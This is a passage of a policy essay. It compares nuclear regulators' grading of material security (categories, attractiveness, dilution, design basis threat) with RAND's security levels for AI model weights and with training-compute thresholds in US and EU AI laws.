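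The Energy Department's standard allows an alternative to a fixed radiation threshold. A site lists every task a thief would have to complete, estimates how long each would take, and works out whether the radiation would disable the thief before the last one is done. This is a better measure of the protection the radiation provides, but it takes more work, and the result depends on the site's assumptions about the thief's speed and equipment.

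A material's category can also rise as its radioactivity fades. A typical spent fuel assembly from a pressurised-water reactor, a common type of power reactor, contains 4 to 5 kilograms of plutonium, more than twice the Category I cut-off. The NRC treats the fuel as Category III while it is highly radioactive. After many years in storage, its dose rate falls below 100 rem per hour and the allowance for radiation no longer applies. Under a strict reading of the rules, the fuel is then Category I, even though its plutonium content has not increased.

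The category should rise as spent fuel cools, because cooler fuel is easier to steal. But the size of the jump is harder to defend, since the plutonium is still inside a heavy assembly and a thief would have to separate it chemically. The NRC staff wrote that "intuitively we know" old spent fuel doesn't need Category I protection. That is probably true, but intuition is a weak basis for a regulator to grant an exemption. The staff expected a table with attractiveness levels to put the fuel in Category II or III.

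Some storage sites keep their casks above the threshold by packing newer fuel in with the old, but a site whose reactor closed long ago has no newer fuel to add. Wilkey and Crawford describe a more gradual scale in the Energy Department's rules of the time. Those rules put moderately radioactive material, between 15 and 100 units per hour, at level D and only the most radioactive material at level E.

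Raising the radiation threshold might move some research reactor fuel from Category II to Category I, which would require guards that a university would struggle to pay for. American law requires the NRC to regulate these reactors as lightly as it safely can. The staff hoped that giving credit for the fuel's form would offset a higher threshold, so they preferred to consider the two changes together.

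### The NRC's attempt to grade by form

The staff's 2009 paper offered the commissioners only two options, to keep the existing scheme or to add attractiveness to it. One argument for the change was the problems with exemptions under the existing scheme. Whenever the table required too much protection for some material, its owner applied for an exemption, and NRC staff had to analyse the case. The staff could handle the requests they had but expected new kinds of plant to bring many more. The decisions often relied on secret information, so the public couldn't check them, and granting exemptions one by one had made security inconsistent.

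Mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, combines plutonium and uranium oxides, and one assembly weighs 500 to 600 kilograms. Its plutonium content makes it Category I under the NRC's rules. When the Catawba nuclear station in the United States applied to test MOX fuel, a few participants in the licensing hearings wanted full Category I protection, while others thought a power plant's ordinary security was enough. The NRC chose a level of protection in between and later wrote it into its rules as a special case. The Energy Department's table would have placed the fuel no higher than Category II, without the need for a hearing.

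The other argument was that categories affect how plants are designed. Under the existing table, most of the area of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium and uranium from spent fuel, would be Category I. Its designers would therefore make it as small as possible to save on guards and barriers. If the rules allowed a lower category for diluted material, the designers could choose a larger plant that kept the plutonium mixed with other materials, and might avoid producing pure plutonium at all.

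A company that dilutes its plutonium to reach a lower category is gaming a threshold, much as reactor designers do when they choose 19.75% enrichment, but the result is better because the diluted plutonium is harder to use. Gaming a threshold also reduces the danger when the threshold closely follows the danger.

In August 2009 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote to the NRC to support the idea and ask for new rules on reprocessing plants and MOX by 2012. Most of the changes the staff described would have lowered a material's category, which probably helps explain the industry's support.

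The commissioners approved part of the request in 2010 and left reprocessing for a separate rule, which the agency dropped in 2021 for lack of interest from industry. In 2015 the staff published a regulatory basis, the technical case that comes before a proposed rule. It proposed a "dilution factor", the weight of the fissile material divided by the total weight of everything that a thief couldn't easily separate from it by mechanical means. That total would exclude a fuel rod's metal cladding, which can be removed mechanically, but include the rest of the fuel, because separating it takes a chemical step such as dissolving it in acid.

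As Horowitz recounts, solids would be "moderately dilute" if plutonium or uranium-233 made up at least 1% but less than 10% of the weight, or if uranium-235 made up at least 1% but less than 20%. A moderately dilute Category I holding would get roughly Category II protection, with enough delay for local police to recover the material. Undiluted Category I material would need a minimum number of armed responders always on site. (The document gives the minimum as eight in one place and ten in another.)

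In 2016 the commissioners suspended work on the proposal so that they could consult other agencies. When they resumed it in 2018, they dropped attractiveness from the rule and limited it to making public regulations out of the security orders that the NRC had issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In 2019 the staff recommended that the commissioners drop what remained of the rule. *Enhanced Security of Special Nuclear Material*, a draft notice that the NRC never issued, gives their reasons. The rule would have cost $770,000 more than it was worth. Licensees were already following the orders, so the rule would not have improved security. Some of the orders were too sensitive to publish and would have had to stay in force beside the new regulations, which companies complained would be confusing. The calculation covered only the 2001 orders, so it was not a judgment on grading by form.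 The staff didn't weigh the savings from fewer exemptions or better plant designs, because by then neither was in the rule.

In *Staff Requirements* (2021), a short memorandum, the NRC's commissioners rejected the recommendation and asked for a paper with a full range of options. The law firm Morgan Lewis gives the vote as 2 to 1 in *Commission Denies NRC Staff Request to Discontinue ISFSI Security Rulemaking* (2022). The NRC then returned to attractiveness. In the presentation *Status Update on SECY Option Paper for Enhanced Security* (2023), Reed, an NRC security specialist, listed three levels of dilution and stressed that they depended on the share of fissile material by weight, which is different from enrichment.

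In May 2025, the NRC staff had still not sent the options paper but expected to do so that year, according to the NRC's *Supplement to Fuel Cycle Program Integrated Schedule* (2025). The paper was to cover six topics, including security for each of the three categories and the radiation threshold. The NRC had never turned the 2015 proposal into a rule, so in September 2025 Horowitz still described it only as a source of ideas.

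By then the priorities of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had changed. An executive order of May 2025 required it to rewrite its regulations and remove unnecessary burdens. The NRC cited that order in February 2026 when it dropped three planned rules on the security of spent fuel and of an underground repository (Nuclear News, *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*, 2026). In June 2026 it proposed security changes that include lighter requirements for many spent-fuel stores. Stores outside an operating reactor's protected area could follow rules written for storage sites, and would no longer have to defend against the design basis threat. This would grade the fuel by its location, which avoids the problem of old fuel rising in category but does not solve it.

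The same month, the NRC also proposed a simpler way to license reprocessing plants, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026). The staff had expected the categories to distort the designs of these plants. Seventeen years after the staff's paper, diluting plutonium still did not lower its category under the table in force.

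## Security levels for weights grade the attacker, not the model

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes five classes of attacker and a level of security that would probably stop each one. These levels, SL1 to SL5, are the most widely used vocabulary for describing how well a company protects its model weights, and both AI companies and their critics use them. The levels depend on the attacker and not on what the model can do, whereas nuclear regulators decided how to guard material based on the material itself.

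### Five attackers, five levels

With help from 32 experts it interviewed, RAND sorted attacks into classes by the resources behind them. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at leading AI companies, and most of the others were security specialists from government and industry. Each class describes an operation, so an intelligence agency's routine attempt can be class 4, while a theft that the same agency makes its top priority can be class 5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study about protecting research ideas, reprints the definitions.

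| Level | Operations it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
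| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit this scale badly because a disgruntled researcher may have little money or hacking skill but already has access. RAND put insiders in class 3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal syndicate.

RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. It placed each protection in the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method that the protection guards against. Eight methods looked infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states, so a company needs protection against them only at SL4 and above. The scores are rough because most experts rated only a minority of the methods, and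 RAND calls the results a "center of mass" of opinion, which is looser than an average.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. At SL1 a company relies on commercial security products and ordinary good practice. At SL2 it keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them and has outsiders review its security. RAND doesn't count insiders among the threats that SL2 addresses, and calls them one of the biggest risks that remain. At SL3 the company therefore gives fewer people access and makes them work through software that hinders copying. At SL4 it no longer trusts software alone at critical points, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights, except for copies that serve customers, stay on a completely isolated network with protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence. The company needs two independent layers of security at SL3, four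 at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND's claims for the levels get weaker towards the top. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. Stopping most attacks may not be enough if attackers keep trying. If a system stopped nine operations in ten, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed.

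### The missing column

A company with three models can use RAND's study to plan SL3 security, but not to decide which of them needs it. RAND states that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". The international nuclear table would have the same gap if it had instructions about guards and fences but no rows for plutonium and uranium.

RAND expected others to fill the gap. When it wrote the study, several AI companies had published policies that matched safety measures to a model's capabilities, but without concrete plans for security. RAND's levels gave them a common scale. General computer security standards increasingly let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND thought this was reasonable when a breach mainly hurts the organisation itself, but a problem when it could hurt everyone else.

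Companies have since linked the levels to capabilities. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends SL2 for a model that gives some help with weapons of mass destruction and SL4 for one that can automate AI research.

RAND suggests that companies might apply the measures by default to unassessed models that could be dangerous. This makes sense because a developer can test a model only once its weights exist, and by then someone could steal them.

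*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, offers a partial way to sort models. A company would identify which of its internal models pose more risk than its leading public model, such as versions without safeguards, and secure them against at least class 4 attackers. This is simpler than measuring danger on an absolute scale. But the line would move whenever the company released a more dangerous model, and an internal model could then fall below it without becoming safer.

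The strength of the likely attacker doesn't measure how much harm a stolen model could do. Industrial spies are in class 3, but a model they want for its commercial value may pose no danger to the public. A model that could help make a biological weapon might interest only a small terrorist group with far fewer resources than a state. Protecting that model only against the terrorists wouldn't be enough, because a state or a criminal gang could steal the weights first and then lose or publish them. Someone has to estimate the harm that could be done by anyone who might end up with a copy.

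### The design basis threat

Nuclear security also bases protection on a description of possible attackers, called the design basis threat, which Energy Department sites use when they check for roll-up. It includes details such as the attackers' number, weapons, vehicles and training, and whether an employee is helping them. Intelligence agencies assess who might try to steal material or sabotage a plant, the regulator decides which of those threats the operator must handle, and the operator plans its guards and barriers to match. The public version of the American description refers to well-trained attackers willing to kill or be killed, but the numbers and weapons are secret.

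The category of nuclear material helps determine whether its protection must be based on a design basis threat, which describes the attackers to prepare for. The IAEA's 2011 recommendations call for one for the theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could have severe radiological consequences. For other material, a government can use a less detailed threat assessment. The NRC's design basis threat for theft also covers Category I amounts. For smaller amounts, its rules aim to reduce the chance of theft in proportion to the consequences and to help find missing material. A plant manager can weigh the plutonium, look up its category and find out which attackers to prepare for. An AI developer who uses RAND's levels has to choose the attacker without first measuring the model and looking up its category.

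Mitch and colleagues put those steps back in their illustrative law. A developer would register and assess its model, and the model would get a tier based on its risk before the developer submitted a security plan. The requirements would include goals for protection against states.

The design basis threat also limits the operator's duty. American rules don't require a company that builds a reactor to protect it against attack by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. To meet SL4 or SL5, by contrast, an AI company has to keep out foreign intelligence agencies. A practical reason for the difference is that a state can steal files in peacetime without sending soldiers across a border. But a law that required SL5 would give a private company a job that nuclear law leaves to the state. RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach SL5.

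Both kinds of description need updating. The NRC strengthened its design basis threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. RAND defined its classes by people, time and money, and AI is increasing what attackers can do with each. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A gang with ten hackers and $1 million is still in class 3, but the measures that would have stopped it in 2024 may no longer do so. Companies that keep following the 2024 list could therefore meet SL3 without being able to stop the attackers it describes.

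### How nuclear security grades secrets and computers

Since weights are a computer file, the nuclear rules for information and computers may be a closer model than the rules for plutonium.

American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. The Atomic Energy Act calls this information Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for whatever the government has declassified. This gives officials a safe default while they decide whether to release something. The law can also apply to private work, as it did in 2001, when the Energy Department classified parts of a laser enrichment process developed by Silex Systems, an Australian company.

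Officials grade classified information by its content, using guides that list each topic's classification. Some subjects have extra restrictions, such as crude, simple or innovative designs for improvised nuclear devices, which the Energy Department puts in a special category called Sigma 20. A crude bomb is much less effective than any nuclear weapon in the American arsenal, but its design would be more useful to a terrorist group that could never build a modern warhead. A grading system for models could likewise give a high grade to a modest model if it would help people who otherwise couldn't cause great harm.

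Under the IAEA's guidance on computer security, a site assigns each computer system a security level based on what the system does and what would happen if an attacker interfered with it. The IAEA's example has five levels, and level 1 is the strictest, the reverse of RAND's numbering. The system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency would be at level 1, while office computers would be at level 5. The site groups systems into zones and controls the connections between them. A level 1 system can send out readings, but systems with weaker protection cannot send data to it. The guidance treats a system that an attacker has secretly altered as worse than one that has visibly failed, because operators may keep trusting the altered system.

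Both schemes set the grade by the possible consequences, which RAND's levels do not do. Many of their protections also suit weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) bases its building requirements on American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. It replaces "Classified Information" in those rules with "SL5-protected information", and government clearances with a company's own vetting.

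But a model is harder to classify than a document, which an official can read and compare with a guide. Nobody can find out what a model can do by reading its weights, so if a guide for models included an entry such as "gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon", someone would have to test the model to see whether the entry applied. The consequences of losing a model are also harder to trace than those of losing a reactor's control system, because the control system can do damage only through the equipment it is connected to, while a thief can choose what to connect a stolen model to.

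Weights also differ from most secrets in their size, which makes them more like nuclear material. An employee can remember the main idea of a weapon design, but *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation. A company can therefore protect weights by controlling how much data leaves its systems.

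Thiergart and colleagues do this with "weight enclaves", the isolated parts of a network where computers have direct access to the weights. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent theft even if other protections fail. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, for example, a one-terabyte model would take at least 100 days to steal. Similarly, nuclear sites account for material down to the gram to notice small thefts before they add up to a large one.

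The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about limits of this kind. Some thought them extremely useful and possible to introduce without much disruption, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses in mind. An enclave that only runs experiments needs to send out little data, but a service with millions of users sends out text all day.

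Nuclear rules for information and computers are the better guide to how much protection a set of weights needs, because they base protection on what someone could do with the protected item. The rules for nuclear material are more useful for deciding how to guard the weights, since a thief has to move a large, measurable quantity of data.

### Who has reached which level

No company has reached SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that this was "currently not possible", and in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* still called protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study, concluded that no existing facility or plan could both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against a capable state's top-priority operations. Nevo proposed that the US government and companies together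 build facilities that could do both, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, as it owns the national laboratories.

Thiergart and colleagues want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and secure chips. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, whose technical contributors include security engineers from leading AI companies. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the group is working with AI companies on prototypes of SL5 data centres.

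The standard is meant mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would give up less by keeping the model on an isolated network. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the standard may be ready just as companies need it, or slightly late.

Each weight enclave has to be in a single building, and staff must carry the data on encrypted drives for any transfer above the bandwidth limit. These rules could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, a problem that remains unsolved. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

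The SL5 standard applies to "covered models", which are those that pass capability thresholds the company itself has chosen. It is the most detailed plan so far for the strongest level of protection, but the company that would pay for that protection decides which models need it.

Government standards are less advanced. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists threats to AI data centres and possible defences. It describes a security framework for the whole data centre as work in progress. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July 2026 workshop included talks on the SL5 standard and on a "RAND SL3 Standard". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from an existing set of security controls and adding what AI needs, as Thiergart and colleagues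 did with NIST's general catalogue.

Estimates of the security companies have achieved differ by about one level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, with some SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, limits how much data can leave its systems, but enforces the limit through its network, while SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2, and finds Google DeepMind's statement that it has implemented SL2 credible.

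The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters because SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders or organised criminals. In April 2026 a group of unauthorised users used Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model is different from taking its weights, but the incident is some evidence against the higher estimate, since SL3 is supposed to deal with people who misuse inside access.

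Neither estimate comes from an independent test. RAND warned that judging whether a real system meets a level is difficult and even controversial, and it offered its lists of measures as a guide rather than a compliance standard. The NRC stages mock attacks on nuclear sites to check whether they are protected against its design basis threat. Nevo proposes a similar approach for AI, with American intelligence and military hackers trying to break into strategically important systems every quarter. Until someone runs such tests, a company's level depends mostly on which measures it says it has in place.

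Experts also disagree about whether the top level can work. Those RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but had no common view on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. Others said that no system could be a significant obstacle to a top-priority operation by a leading state. This disagreement is hard to settle from public evidence, because most such operations stay secret.

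The pessimists have a good case, since RAND's examples of serious breaches include American intelligence agencies that had invested heavily in security. But SL5 could be worth having even if it stopped only some of these operations. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than a hundred class 4 operations a year, but only a handful in class 5. If stealing a company's weights requires one of that handful, a state has to give up much more to do it and may choose another target.

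This wouldn't be enough for a model whose theft would be intolerable. Nuclear policy has sometimes removed material that is hard to guard, for example by converting research reactors from weapons-grade uranium to less enriched fuel. If no level of security can reliably protect the most dangerous weights, a category system for models would need a similar option, such as removing the dangerous ability from the model or not training it.

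## Training compute as the measured quantity

A company can't use RAND's security levels to decide which protection each of its models needs until somebody measures the models. Most laws that sort models do so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train one. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Compute is AI's closest equivalent to kilograms of plutonium, because it is one number that the developer knows and an outsider can check.

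A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies plan large runs carefully, since one run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. Developers can therefore put strong security in place before there are any weights to steal or test.

### Calculating the number

The standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

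The parameters are the individual weights, and the tokens are the word fragments the model reads. For each token, the computer performs two operations per weight: it multiplies by the weight and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weight takes roughly four more. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the formula counts only those.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

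6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's cut-off of 10^25 and well under the usual American one of 10^26.

Another method is to count chips and hours. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the time, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations would take 10,000 of them more than five weeks, even at full speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the hours without seeing the model or its training data.

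No standard method for measuring training compute existed when Heim and Koessler wrote. They thought the details hardly mattered, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. The details matter more to a developer whose model falls just under a legal cut-off.

### What the laws require

Five American and European measures have used compute to decide whose weights need protection, or who has to report on it.

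| Measure | Cut-off in FLOP | Duty concerning weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government how the company protects them | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | 10^26, or higher if open-weight models catch up | Get a licence to export them, and meet security conditions for storage in some countries | Never enforced, now repealed |
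| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish how the company secures unreleased weights | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a similar account | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |

The executive order's lower cut-off for biology worked like the plutonium row in the nuclear table, where Category I starts at a smaller mass than for uranium. But Heim and Koessler doubted that compute was a good measure for specialised biological tools. These tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so very many developers could exceed a cut-off low enough to catch them. The quality of the tools' data also matters much more.

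The Diffusion Rule came closest to a category table for weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced it in January 2025. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries and territories could send such weights to most of the world without a licence.

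If they stored the weights outside that group, their data centres had to meet detailed conditions. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, required companies to apply the controls that the American government demands of its most sensitive cloud services, vet staff, keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast data could leave through every interface. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, access had to go through a narrow, well-defined API. For a one-terabyte model, that condition would apply once the permitted rate reached about 5.5 gigabytes a day.

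The cut-off could also rise. The rule exempted a closed model if it had used less compute than developers would need to match the best open-weight model on common benchmarks. This makes sense as protection against theft, since there is little to gain from stealing a model when an equally good one is free to download. But one strong open-weight release, from any country, could end the controls on many closed models at once. The exemption also required converting benchmark scores into a number of operations, which developers could do themselves or ask BIS to confirm.

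BIS told enforcement officials to ignore the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The Commerce Department objected to the burden on companies and the insult to countries in the second tier, but not to compute as a measure. The formal repeal took another year and a half, according to Gayed's investment newsletter (*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). Meanwhile, American export policy has concentrated on chips. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

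The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", but the developer can argue that its model doesn't. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as the number of users. Under the Act's timetable, the duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to impose fines in August 2026. The Act doesn't define adequate cybersecurity, though a code of practice adds detail.

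California's duty to publish a security plan applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a dangerous model is exempt. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Both states require companies to describe their security but largely let them choose the level of protection. Apart from the abandoned Diffusion Rule, these measures use a property and a cut-off to decide what they cover, but they have hardly any equivalent of the nuclear rules on vaults and guards.

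### How fast a cut-off ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that this efficiency improves about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 leading chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study.

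If the yearly gain is g, the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold in 1 ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed halves in | Falls tenfold in | An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in January 2025 takes, in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 3.3 years | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |

At the middle rate, the American cut-off falls to the European one in about two years. A regulator who can tolerate a threefold error would have to revise the cut-off every year. Nuclear regulators have never had this problem. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen by a factor of three each year, the two-kilogram cut-off for Category I would have had to drop to 34 milligrams within a decade. *Mechanisms to Verify* adds that the compute needed could fall faster if AI takes over more of the research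 that produces better algorithms.

Lowering the cut-off to keep up with better algorithms would extend the law to more and more developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26-operation training run costs about $70 million, using an optimistic rental price. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips give 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost of reaching the same ability falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, to under $5 million after two years. A company that can just afford such a run may have no money left for the security the law would require.

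A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep using more compute. The International AI Safety Report estimates that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, and warned that regulators might not keep up. Regulators would therefore have reason to raise the threshold to keep their work manageable, even though they might need to lower it to keep covering the same abilities.

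Heim and Koessler argue that the pace of algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast the compute threshold should fall. The threshold could fall more slowly if society gets better at defending itself against a given ability. That is reasonable, but a regulator would have to judge how far defences had improved, which training compute does not measure.

### Compute that the count leaves out

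Distillation gets around a cut-off more directly. A developer uses a large teacher model to write text, then trains a smaller student model on it. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes how a student nearly as capable as its teacher could stay under the 10^25 cut-off.

Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens to train a student model with 8 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 8 × 10^23 in total, and training the student takes another 5 × 10^22. The EU AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic data as well as the compute used for training. The student's total is still less than a tenth of the Act's threshold, because the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher aren't counted.

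Fenwick notes that the EU can still classify such a student model by its benchmark results. New York's legislature took a different approach in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. That would cover a large commercial student model but not the one in the example, which would cost well under $1 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.

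A measure of training compute must either include or exclude reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first and largest stage. Later stages usually added about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of was 14%, excluding a small robotics model.

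This advice is now outdated. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model's reinforcement learning as using about as much compute as its pre-training. A model that uses 6 × 10^25 operations for each stage is below the American cut-off if a regulator counts only pre-training, but above it if the regulator counts both stages, as California's law does.

Developers and users can also spend compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or by keeping the best of many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as powerful as the models above it. According to the paper, a model of GPT-4's generation probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal running compute, but in one case performance kept improving as compute rose by a factor of 10,000.

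A threshold that included the compute used to run a model would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The paper considers adding a second threshold below the one at 10^26, which might catch models that get good results from the compute used to run them.

The danger from stolen weights depends partly on how many chips the thief has. A government with large data centres can get more out of the same file than a criminal gang. Training compute can't reflect that difference, so whoever sets the grade has to assume a thief with plenty of chips or accept that the grade will be too low for some thieves.

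A developer can also avoid a duty that begins at 10^26 by ending a run at 9.9 × 10^25, which gives up 1% of the compute and almost no ability. Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game because, with the same methods, less compute gives a weaker and therefore safer model. Their reasoning holds for a developer who has to cut a run by nine-tenths, but developers can still finish just under the cut-off, as reactor designers do with enrichment.

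### A filter or a grade

Heim and Koessler describe how more training compute tends to lower a model's loss (its average error in predicting text), how lower loss tends to mean greater abilities, and how greater abilities tend to mean greater risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect, so compute is only a crude guide to risk, and Heim and Koessler don't want it to decide the final level of protection.

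They conclude from this that a crude measure should trigger inexpensive duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notification and testing, while expensive and lasting duties should wait for a better measure. Strong security may begin as a precaution when a large training run starts, as long as the developer can relax it once tests show that the model is safe enough. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

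*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is the best-known case against compute thresholds. Hooker calls current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, and observes that none of the policies includes a reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over another number. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a cut-off is in the right place. The laws also don't specify in detail how to count operations, which makes the total easy to manipulate.

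Hooker's main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is much smaller, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama 3 8B still took only roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute, so the example supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

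Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set automatically at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A percentile would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it is a poor basis for security because a model can fall below the threshold when the threshold rises, without becoming any safer. The Diffusion Rule's comparison with the best open-weight model was better in this respect, because it relaxed protection only when thieves had less to gain.

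Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribed existing laws. The two sides agree that compute shouldn't settle the final category, so their dispute is about using it as the first filter. Later work hasn't resolved this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the thresholds a simple though imprecise way to select models for closer attention, and looks for ways to protect them from evasion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes Hooker's concern more seriously, describing better algorithms as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based governance. It adds that fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a finished model, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training.

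Missing a dangerous model is a worse error for a compute filter than flagging a harmless one, because later testing will clear the harmless model, but nobody tests the models that the filter lets through. Distillation and better algorithms both cause misses, so they weaken compute even in the modest role that Heim and Koessler give it. A lower cut-off would reduce misses but require testing more models. The filter is still useful for security because it can identify a very large run that needs protection from its first day, which no later test can do.

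### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. It adjusts raw compute much as the Energy Department's effective quantity adjusts the mass of plutonium for its form.

Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^26 operations using the methods of the reference date, and another uses 4 × 10^25 operations with methods three times as efficient. The second model has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it ranks above the first even though its training used less than half as many operations.

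Adding up holdings makes sense for effective quantities of nuclear material but not for effective compute, because two stolen models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each are not equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

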